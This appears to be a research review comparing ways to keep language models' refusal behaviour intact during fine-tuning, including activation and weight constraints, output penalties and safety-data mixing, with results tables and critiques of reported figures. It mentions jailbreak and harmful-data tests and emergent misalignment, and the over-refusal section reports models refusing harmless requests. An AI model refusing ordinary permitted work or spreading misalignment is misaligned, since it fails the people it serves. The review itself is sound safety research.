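CWAC protects SAE features rather than the refusal direction itself. While a feature is active, its value depends on the activation's projection onto one row of W_enc, so holding that value steady works much like a ProCon penalty along that row. If the refusal direction is a combination of the protected rows, holding all the features steady also keeps the refusal projection steady. Otherwise, the activation can still move along the part of the refusal direction that the rows don't cover.

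*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) provides a way to measure the overlap. It projects the refusal direction r onto the span of the chosen features' decoder vectors (columns of W_dec) and computes

Coverage = ‖projection of r‖ / ‖r‖

For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the chosen vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the projection is (0.6, 0, 0) and the coverage is 0.6. A hundred random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would cover about 0.16 of r's length. That study ranks features by how closely their decoder vectors align with the refusal direction, which makes high coverage more likely. Peng and colleagues don't report coverage, and for their penalty the rows of W_enc would matter more than the decoder vectors, so we don't know how much of the refusal direction CWAC holds in place.

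### Results on harmless training data

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-IT on each of three tasks: classifying the sentiment of short texts (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AGNEWS) and solving math problems (GSM8K). The table shows results averaged over the three tasks. Harmfulness is again the percentage of answers flagged as unsafe.

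| Model | Harmfulness, plain | Harmfulness, AsFT | Harmfulness, SPPFT | Harmfulness, CWAC | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.45% | 18.88% | 24.52% | 10.81% | 85.04% | 85.12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.03% | 17.64% | 20.22% | 9.77% | 87.16% | 87.78% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.45% | 33.70% | 36.77% | 24.22% | 85.75% | 85.61% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.23% | 29.49% | 19.69% | 10.05% | 90.74% | 91.59% |

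CWAC had the lowest harmfulness in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task; SPPFT did better in the other two, news classification with Mistral and with Gemma. The other three baselines had higher average harmfulness than CWAC on every model: Lisa, which penalises drift in the weights while alternating between two training stages; SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the training data; and BEA, which plants a trigger phrase for safe answers.

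The researchers don't give harmfulness scores from before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not have caused the harmfulness that remains. Mistral's score of 24.22% could be close to its original level, since other studies found that early Mistral chat models answered many harmful requests before fine-tuning.

The mathematics results are hard to reconcile with those in other papers. Plain fine-tuning brought Llama-2-7B to 70.81% on GSM8K, more than twice the 32.2% that Du and colleagues obtained from a chat model of the same size and generation. The training methods differ, but the gap is very large. Four of the five baselines scored between 32% and 46%, much closer to the results in other studies. CWAC reached 72.56%, so its large lead over the baselines may partly reflect differences in training or scoring.

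On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, CWAC again had the lowest harmfulness on three models, while SafeInstr and AsFT had lower harmfulness on Gemma. Mistral's accuracy was 64.53% with plain fine-tuning and 90.72% with CWAC. A gain as large as 26 points suggests that something went wrong in the plain run, although a constraint can improve accuracy by preventing overfitting. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction-following, stayed within about two points of plain fine-tuning on every model.

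None of these comparisons includes GuardSpace, which would have been the most informative baseline because of its fuller projection. The researchers say they mainly tested explicit harmful requests, so resistance to more advanced jailbreaks remains largely untested.

### Results with harmful data mixed in

In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced part of the training data with harmful requests and compliant answers. The table shows the percentage of model answers flagged as unsafe.

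| Harmful share of training data | Llama-2, SST-2, plain | Llama-2, SST-2, AsFT | Llama-2, SST-2, CWAC | Llama-3, GSM8K, plain | Llama-3, GSM8K, AsFT | Llama-3, GSM8K, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7% | 38.5% | 10.5% | 68.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 58.6% | 13.8% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 43.6% | 22.6% | 82.5% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 45.8% | 30.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

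CWAC was the safest method in every row. On SST-2, its harmfulness tripled as the share of harmful data rose from 5% to 50%. On GSM8K, its harmfulness rose only slightly with up to 20% harmful data.

It is unclear whether CWAC was trained on the same data as the other methods. According to the appendix, the harmful prompts in these mixtures were used only to compute the baseline features and the penalty, not the main training loss. Read literally, this means CWAC was never trained to give the harmful answers, which would make the comparison unfair if the other methods were. However, harmfulness on SST-2 rose with the harmful share, which suggests that some harmful answers did enter the loss, since there would otherwise be little reason for the increase. The researchers would need to clarify this before anyone relies on the size of CWAC's lead.

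The GSM8K results are also inconsistent with the test on clean data. AsFT's harmfulness on Llama-3 was 23.78% with no harmful training examples, but 11.5% when 5% of the examples were harmful. Harmful examples are unlikely to have made the model safer, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, or the scores vary a lot between runs.

### Learning rate and cost

Peng and colleagues also varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, training for five epochs each time. As the rate rose to 10⁻⁴, harmfulness rose from 53% to 80% with plain fine-tuning, from 47% to 82% with AsFT, and from 35% to 68% with CWAC. CWAC was safer at each of these rates, but at 68% most of its protection was gone. It was also no less sensitive to the rate, since its score rose by 33 points compared with 27 for plain fine-tuning, although Peng and colleagues describe it as much more stable.

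These scores are also much higher than those in the main experiments, where CWAC used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for three epochs and never exceeded 26% on clean data. The two extra epochs could explain part of the difference. The test's description doesn't name the model or dataset, so it is hard to tell what else changed.

The extra computation is modest. Training the SAE took about 6.5 hours on one Nvidia A800, a data-centre graphics processor, and computing the projectors for Llama-2 7B took 18 minutes. The SAE and projectors can be reused for later fine-tuning runs on the same model. An epoch took 44 to 46 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for plain fine-tuning, and memory use rose from 44.2 GB to 46 GB.

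The researchers say only that CWAC constrains "intermediate layers", but its memory use gives a rough idea of how many. A full projector for one layer of Llama-2 7B has about 121 million entries and takes up 0.24 GB at two bytes per entry. The extra 1.8 GB could hold only about seven projectors, even if the SAE took up none of it, and the model has 32 layers. CWAC could constrain more layers if it stores the projectors in compressed form or outside GPU memory.

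### The ablation, cell by cell

The ablation repeats the harmless-data experiment with each constraint alone and with both together. The table gives the harmfulness scores.

| Model | Task | Plain fine-tuning | Weight constraint only | Activation constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 57.12% | **12.05%** | 22.56% | 15.76% |
| Llama-2-7B | AGNEWS | 43.21% | 12.87% | 15.12% | **10.12%** |
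| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 50.12% | 18.55% | 21.04% | **12.38%** |
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 60.12% | 20.34% | 23.21% | **10.12%** |
| Llama-3-8B | AGNEWS | 44.25% | 12.76% | 14.98% | **10.54%** |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 52.35% | 18.23% | 20.87% | **12.01%** |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 55.34% | **22.11%** | 33.21% | 25.34% |
| Mistral-7B | AGNEWS | 60.87% | **15.76%** | 20.12% | 21.01% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 78.12% | **19.87%** | 42.34% | 25.12% |
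| Gemma-2-9B | SST-2 | 52.12% | 19.45% | 23.12% | **7.98%** |
| Gemma-2-9B | AGNEWS | 38.76% | **13.12%** | 15.67% | 14.01% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 55.34% | 18.45% | 21.12% | **8.23%** |

The combination had the lowest (safest) score in seven of the 12 rows, and the weight constraint alone had the lowest in the other five. The weight constraint alone beat the activation constraint alone in all 12. On Mistral, the weight constraint alone was safer than the combination on all three tasks, averaging 19.25% compared with 23.82%. On Mistral's AGNEWS run, even the activation constraint alone did slightly better than the combination.

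Averaged over the 12 rows, harmfulness was 54.0% after plain fine-tuning, 22.8% with the activation constraint, 17.0% with the weight constraint and 14.4% with both. Adding the activation constraint to the weight constraint therefore lowered harmfulness by only 2.6 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. It lowered harmfulness by an average of 6.2 points on Llama-3, 6.9 on Gemma and 1.7 on Llama-2, and raised it by an average of 4.6 points on Mistral.

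The two constraints seem to prevent much of the same damage. Alone, the weight constraint multiplied average harmfulness by 0.31 and the activation constraint multiplied it by 0.42. If these effects were independent, the combination would have scored about 7%, half the observed figure. The original models may already have scored above 7% before fine-tuning, which would have left less damage for the constraints to prevent.

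Some overlap wouldn't be surprising, since a weight update acts by changing activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) found a related redundancy when training a weight update and an activation edit together to improve task performance. Early in training, the two tended to converge on the same subspace, and joint training helped only when the researchers forced them into perpendicular subspaces. Those experiments studied how a model learns a task rather than how to prevent unwanted changes, so they support the comparison with CWAC only loosely.

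Mistral's results may reflect its weaker original safety. The penalty pulls features towards their original values on the sampled harmful prompts. If the original model answered some of those prompts, the penalty would help preserve the features associated with answering them. Peng and colleagues compute the projector from prompts that the model refuses, but they don't mention filtering the penalty's prompts this way. They also don't discuss why Mistral differs from the other models.

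On GSM8K, adding the activation penalty to the weight constraint raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on every model, and the combination scored slightly higher than plain fine-tuning. A gain this large is also odd, because CWAC only adds a restriction to the weight-only version. The penalty might reduce overfitting, or the researchers might have tuned the full method more carefully than its two parts. They don't report how they tuned each version.

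### How reliable are these differences?

Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. The only indication of noise comes from methods that appear in both the main comparison and the ablation, which used the same models and tasks. CWAC's two scores were within one point of each other in 9 of the 12 cells, but its harmfulness on Llama-2 with SST-2 was 9.85% in one experiment and 15.76% in the other. Other methods varied more. For example, AsFT on Gemma with GSM8K scored 47.53% in the main comparison and 22.12% in the ablation.

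If CWAC's largest gap of 5.9 points is a fair guide to the noise, the difference between the combination and the weight constraint is larger than noise in five rows of the ablation, and all five favour the combination. These are GSM8K for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma, and SST-2 for Llama-3 and Gemma. No row that favours the weight constraint has a difference that large, though Mistral's three results all point the same way, which is suggestive. If AsFT's gap of 25 points is the better guide, none of the differences is large enough to interpret.

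Four of the paper's printed averages don't match the rows they summarize. The harmfulness scores for the weight constraint on Llama-2 average 14.49%, but the printed average is 17.82%. The correct figure reduces the apparent benefit of the combination on that model from 5.1 points to 1.7. The scores for the activation constraint on Llama-3 average 19.69%, not the printed 19.02%. The other two errors are in the Llama-3 baselines, where AsFT's harmfulness averages 18.82%, not 18.16%, and SPPFT's accuracy averages 77.89%, not 77.22%.

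The table also appears to need checking against the raw results. According to the appendix, each accuracy comes from 1,000 test examples, so a single run can only produce whole tenths of a percent, such as 93.1% or 93.2%. None of the ablation's 72 accuracy figures is a whole tenth. They could be averages of several runs or come from test sets of a different size, but the researchers mention neither. Of the 144 individual accuracy and harmfulness figures, 43 end in .12, where chance would produce one or two, and the researchers don't explain why. The ablation's evidence for coupling is provisional until someone repeats the experiment or the researchers release their raw results.

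A chart in the paper shows harmfulness at each epoch for the same versions. According to the text, CWAC had the lowest score on all four models at every epoch, but this conflicts with the Mistral results in the table. Another chart shows that CWAC kept activations on held-out harmful prompts closer to their original values than the baselines did, for Llama-2 and Gemma. This second chart omits the versions with only one constraint, so it can't show whether combining the constraints limits drift better than using either one alone.

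The calibration prompts could overlap with the test prompts. Peng and colleagues call the calibration set "held-out" and the test prompts "unseen", but they don't say where the calibration prompts came from or how they kept the two sets apart. The SAE's training data would be even harder to keep separate, because it includes about 70 million tokens of harmful prompts from unnamed sources. For the tests with harmful data, the researchers took training examples from the pool they describe as their safety test set. In the main text, they report that this pool contains 1,400 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, but in the appendix they report 1,177. Any overlap would make CWAC look better at protecting new prompts than it is.

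### Has anyone else tested the combination?

No one seems to have independently replicated CWAC by October 2026, three months after its publication. The paper describes CWAC as the first method to combine a weight subspace with an activation penalty, and no later paper appears to test the same combination. In their main survey of earlier defences, Kim and colleagues discuss GuardSpace, SaLoRA and AsFT but not CWAC. Their method, WSR-Tune, uses activations to choose its coordinates but constrains only weights.

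There also seems to be no published experiment that combines a refusal-direction penalty with null-space projection of the weights. Du and colleagues compared ProCon with Safe LoRA and SWAT but didn't combine it with either. CWAC's weight constraint is the closest match, but its activation constraint protects different quantities, so its ablation can't measure how much a refusal-direction penalty would add.

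Work on a more recent direction penalty shows how the gap between constrained and unconstrained layers can appear in practice. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning examples without harmful content. The 3-billion-parameter model went from fulfilling 10.0% of harmful HEx-PHI requests to 20.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 13.3% to 25.3%. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could still recognise harmful requests with 98% accuracy, but could no longer predict whether the model would refuse them.

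To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues computed a safety direction from the difference between refusals and compliant answers, then penalised the squared movement of activations along it. They started with layers 20 to 26 in the smaller model and 15 to 19 in the larger one, where fine-tuning had changed activations on harmful prompts most relative to harmless ones. When this wasn't enough, activations moved along the direction in layers the penalty didn't cover, so they extended it to more layers. They report that this restored safety while preserving reasoning performance.

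This is evidence that a local activation constraint can leave a gap, as the argument for combining constraints predicts. But the researchers closed the gap by applying the same constraint in more places, without adding a weight constraint. The evidence covers only these two models, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Gemma and Ministral models they tried didn't show the same combination of lost safety and preserved reasoning.

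Some other methods combine ideas from both approaches but don't constrain both weights and activations. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, constrain only activations to protect guard models, which screen requests before they reach another AI system. Their penalty limits movement in a safety subspace and scales the movement along each direction by what they call Fisher information, a quantity more often used to constrain weights. In practice, they estimate it from the average squared projection of the activations onto each direction. If two directions have averages of 9 and 1, their normalised scaling factors are 1.8 and 0.2, and a movement of length 1 adds 3.24 to the penalty along the first direction but only 0.04 along the second. On 20 harmful prompts, the refusal rate of the guard model Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0% after benign fine-tuning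 without the penalty, and to 75% with it.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) works on the weights instead, in models that learn several domains in turn. It splits each LoRA gradient into a part inside a safety subspace and a part perpendicular to it. It always keeps the perpendicular part, and multiplies the safety part by

α = max(0, 1 − λ · tr(F))

where tr(F) measures how important the layer is for safety. With λ = 0.3, a layer with a trace of 2 keeps 40% of the safety part, and a layer with a trace of 4 keeps none. Kim and colleagues describe the method as combining this constraint with corrective replay, which means further training on safety examples. It therefore pairs a weight constraint with safety data, not with an activation penalty.

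*RefusalGuard* is the existing design closest to the missing pairing, since it technically uses both kinds of constraint by freezing weights and penalizing edits. But freezing the weights only moves the learning into the editing modules, and it didn't protect refusal without the penalty. Unlike this freeze, a null-space projection would restrict how the trained parameters respond to harmful prompts.

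## Do these constraints beat simpler safeguards, and who can use them?

Some safeguards need no knowledge of a model's internals. The simplest is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the fine-tuning data, and another is to penalise changes in the model's output probabilities. Few experiments compare either method directly with an activation or weight constraint, and their results conflict on which works better.

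### Mixing safety examples into the data

Safety-data mixing adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the training set, so the ordinary loss trains the model to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarising 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

The benefit of adding safety examples depends heavily on which ones are used. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added random samples from three public safety datasets to the training data for several tasks. Safety improved greatly for some combinations of model, task and dataset, but hardly improved or got worse for others. They then split a set of harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, and gave every prompt the same refusal as its target. In all three models, training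 on the prompts the model had answered produced a lower ASR than training on those it had refused, presumably because a model learns little from a refusal it would give anyway.

Their selection method, DataRx, uses the model's activations only to choose training data. It scores an answer by how much closer its activations are to those of typical refusals than to those of compliant answers. For each prompt, it subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the dataset's safe answer, then adds the examples with the largest gaps to the training data. Scores of 0.3 for the safe answer and −0.1 for the model's answer give a gap of 0.4. With 1% of extra safety examples, Llama3-8B-Instruct's ASR averaged 13.7% across seven tasks when DataRx chose the examples and 59.2% when they were chosen at random.

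The ProCon penalty protected Llama 2 better than safety data did. But Du and colleagues tested only one set of safety examples, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

### Penalising changes in the model's outputs

An output-divergence penalty compares the current model's token probabilities with the original model's:

L = L_task + λ · KL(current, original)

Kaczér and colleagues computed this penalty on the fine-tuning data itself. In the 2025 version of their study, they compared it with LDIFS (the penalty on movement of the whole activation), Safe LoRA and data mixing as defences against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, then asked it unrelated questions to see whether the bad behaviour had spread. They also measured bad answers within each training domain, because a good defence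 should still let the model learn what the data teaches. In separate runs, they tested harmless learning with questions in Faroese and arithmetic with swapped symbols (plus means times, for example).

The first three columns below average the four datasets, and the fourth averages the three versions of the arithmetic task with swapped symbols.

| Method | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, training domain | Swapped arithmetic, accuracy | Faroese, accuracy |
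|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 10.8% | 3.3% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 43.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Mixing in 5% harmless data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 43.9% |

The two methods that need no interpretability were much better at preventing misalignment from spreading. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all, because the original model gives the new answers almost no probability. It didn't hinder the Faroese task, so it may seriously interfere with learning only when a task contradicts what the model already knows. Mixing allowed normal learning, but the model gave many incoherent answers. The 2026 version of the study tested "on-policy" mixing, which normally means the model wrote the added answers itself.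 On Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced incoherent answers from 7.4% with ordinary mixing to 1.8%, with about the same protection.

LDIFS left both misalignment and learning almost unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to have an effect. Kaczér and colleagues found little difference between penalty weights from 0.01 to 1, but they didn't try larger ones. The result is poor evidence against activation constraints in general, and even weaker evidence about penalties on a refusal direction, because emergent misalignment is a different failure from lost refusal.

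An output penalty interferes less with the task if researchers compute it on safety examples instead of the task data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a distillation condition that does this, and it kept Llama's ASR near its original level. The method is a strong simple baseline, but they didn't compare it with ProCon or CWAC.

### How PACT protects safety tokens

PACT, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, introduced, applies an output penalty to only a few tokens. To find them, the researchers have the aligned model answer harmful prompts. At each position in its answers, they compare the probability that the aligned model and its base model give to every token v in the vocabulary:

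d(v) = average of [p_aligned(v) − p_base(v)]

The 50 tokens with the highest d are the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B they include "I" and "cannot", but also "or" and "but". Raising the scores of these 50 tokens during generation lowered the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. Raising the scores of random tokens, or blocking them, had little effect.

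During fine-tuning, PACT multiplies the original model's probability for each safety token by d(v) and rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the target shares q(v). If p(v) are the fine-tuned model's shares of the same tokens, the loss is

L = L_task + λ · average over answer positions of Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

with λ = 3 in the main experiments.

Suppose there are two safety tokens, "cannot" and "can". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and their d values are 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by its d value gives 0.06 and 0.01, so the target shares are 0.86 and 0.14. The model's shares at the start of training are 0.75 and 0.25, so the penalty starts at about 0.03. PACT therefore pushes the model towards the safety tokens with the largest d values, rather than only preserving the original balance between them.

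The formula may also miss the most obvious kind of damage, a drop in the total probability of the safety tokens. Wang and colleagues restrict the fine-tuned model's probabilities to these tokens, which normally means rescaling them to sum to 1. If fine-tuning cuts the probabilities of two safety tokens from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.01, their rescaled shares are still 0.75 and 0.25, so the penalty doesn't change. In practice, the scores of the safety tokens at the start of the answer fell much less with PACT than without it, so the penalty does seem to maintain their overall level indirectly.

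The last part of the method deals with harmful training examples. After reading the first words of a compliant answer, even the original model may expect the answer to continue, which makes its predictions a poor guide to safe behaviour. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions that the original model makes from the answer alone, without seeing the request. The weight on this second set is

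c = σ(I_current − I_no-prompt)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and I is the fraction of safety tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. Wang and colleagues intend c to be small on harmless examples. But I lies between 0 and 1, so c can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73, and it is 0.5 when the two values are equal. The method in effect blends the two sets in roughly equal parts on every example, at least for the early tokens of the answer, after which the weight decays.

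### Does PACT work better than weight constraints and data mixing?

The table gives ASR on HarmBench after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. Constrained SFT is an earlier method that also limits changes in output probabilities.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | Qwen2.5-7B, AGNEWS | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
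| Plain fine-tuning | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Constrained SFT | 80.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 42.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 44.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 9.0% | 57.0% |
| AsFT | 48.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| PACT | 29.5% | 20.5% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 14.5% |

PACT had the lowest ASR in every column. On Qwen, it lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 3.1 points compared with plain fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on AGNEWS with 10% harmful examples, mixing in 500 safety examples left the HarmBench ASR at 84.5%, while PACT reduced it to 1.0%.

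The weight constraints did unusually badly here. AsFT had an attack success rate of 95.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Peng and colleagues reported a harmfulness score of 13.8% for AsFT on Llama-3-8B with the same task and share of harmful data. The models and test prompts differ, but the gap is so wide that we can't rank PACT against CWAC from their separate papers.

The ablation suggests that PACT works mainly because it uses predictions made without the request, rather than because it focuses on safety tokens. With a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, Qwen's HarmBench ASR after training on AGNEWS was 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting them by d lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the request lowered it to 10.5%. This also suggests that output penalties have a general weakness on harmful data, because the original model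 is a poor reference when its input includes the start of a harmful answer.

There is much less evidence that PACT helps with benign data. When Qwen trained on AGNEWS without harmful examples, plain fine-tuning raised its ASR only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was almost no increase to prevent. With PACT, the ASR was 6.0%, but accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

### Who can enforce a constraint?

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers controls the training code, so it can add a penalty or projection to every job. Customers, who supply only the data and perhaps a few settings, can't remove it. Someone who has the weights can run their own code and leave the constraint out. For open models, these methods therefore protect cooperative users from accidental damage but don't stop deliberate misuse. Most of the experiments still use open models because researchers need access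 to the weights and activations.

No fine-tuning service appears to have said publicly that it uses activation or weight constraints on customers' jobs, although one could do so without announcing it. Kaczér and colleagues, who wrote their study with such services in mind, concluded in the 2025 version that the methods they tested probably reduce learning or coherence too much for providers to adopt them. A provider would have to apply the same constraint to thousands of unfamiliar tasks, and some customers may want to train behaviour as far from the model's normal behaviour as the swapped arithmetic.

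Compute and memory also matter to a provider. Mixing in 5% more data adds about 5% to the compute needed for training. PACT took 60% longer than plain fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B and used 82% more memory, while CWAC added less than 10% to the time per epoch.

A provider can also restrict the training settings, which requires no new method. Zhang and colleagues found in *DataRx* that raising the learning rate tenfold usually improved task accuracy but greatly increased the loss of safety. Customers who tune the rate for accuracy alone may therefore unknowingly choose an unsafe one.

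### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%, so a model can have a low ASR and still be useless. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training a model to refuse harmful political prompts reduced unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it also raised wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent safety gain may have come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

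Safety-data mixing is particularly prone to this problem. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples brought diminishing safety gains while wrongful refusals kept rising. Adding harmless examples reduces these refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on refusals of harmful prompts refused about a third of ordinary harmless requests. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks cut this to between 14% and 17%. The attack success rate on one jailbreak benchmark rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

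Accuracy on the fine-tuning task doesn't reveal over-refusal, because few of the task's questions sound dangerous. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found similar task scores across their training conditions, even though training on refusals made Mistral refuse many more harmless requests. Distillation raised Mistral's rate of refusing harmless requests by only 5.1 points on average.

This result gives some reason to expect that constraints that try to reproduce the original model's behaviour cause less over-refusal than training on new refusals does. But neither Du and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their methods for over-refusal. This omission is more serious for PACT, which pushes the model beyond its original preferences. On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT's ASR was 0.0%, compared with 9.5% for the original model, and it is unclear whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

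### Indirect requests, larger models and reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues added persuasive jailbreak prompts to PACT's training data, and its ASR stayed below 4% on all three test sets. They used the same tests as before, so this shows that PACT can withstand more manipulative training data, but it doesn't show whether the finished model resists disguised requests. Du and colleagues did test disguised requests and found that ProCon helped far less against some than against others.

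The largest model tested with PACT has 9 billion parameters, and Kaczér and colleagues tested models only up to 32 billion. Larger models could be more fragile. *SafeAnchor* cites earlier work finding that models tend to return to their pre-training behaviour when fine-tuned again, and that this tendency grows with size. But larger models also have more dimensions in which to learn without disturbing refusal, so the net effect is hard to predict without testing.

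ProCon would need extra computation in reinforcement learning. It records the original model's projections for a fixed set of answers before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new answers, and the original model would have to process each one too. CWAC should be easier to adapt because its penalty uses a fixed set of harmful prompts. Neither method has a published test with reinforcement learning.

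Kaczér and colleagues tested two simpler safeguards in reinforcement learning, a KL penalty and mixing in other data, but measured only their effect on learning. Training on GSM8K without either safeguard raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty, accuracy was 87.7% at a weight of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1, which is lower than before training. Mixing in other data had no clear effect, with accuracies between 88.7% and 93.7%.

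### Repeated fine-tuning

Companies may fine-tune the same model many times, and small losses of safety from each round can add up. *SafeAnchor* tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Besides its gradient projection, the method adds a KL penalty on safety examples and retrains on those examples if refusal falls too far. The table gives the safety score after each domain, averaged over five runs. SafeGrad, another weight-based method, removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with safety.

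| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor lost about two points per domain, compared with about eight for data mixing. Most of the protection came from the weight constraint. After three domains, a strict projection alone raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6, and a looser version raised it to 82.4. The KL penalty added 1.3 points and the retraining another 1.5. It's odd that the looser projection scored higher, since it lets through harmful changes that the strict one removes.

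The safety score averages refusal with truthfulness and freedom from bias, so even a complete loss of refusal could lower it by only 33.3 points. Plain LoRA lowered it by 47.8 points over three domains, so the model must also have become much less truthful or more biased. The main tests don't measure over-refusal, but they include an automated attack that adds text to harmful requests. SafeAnchor's model refused 78.4% of the altered requests and the data-mixing model refused 49.3%, although the researchers used a shortened version of the attack and expect the full version to lower refusal rates.

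Better safety examples might narrow SafeAnchor's lead over data mixing. The examples mixed in for that comparison came from BeaverTails, and random samples from that dataset did poorly in the *DataRx* tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a similar share of safety data, about 9%, but kept only harmful prompts that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Their Llama model's ASR stayed very low, but the model was newer and the tasks were different.

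SafeAnchor's KL penalty also compares the model with its state before training on the current domain, not with the original model. If each round shifts the outputs slightly, the shifted model becomes the reference for the next round, so the penalty never corrects the accumulated change. A provider that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly could avoid this by always using the original model as the reference, but the penalty might then resist changes that earlier customers wanted.
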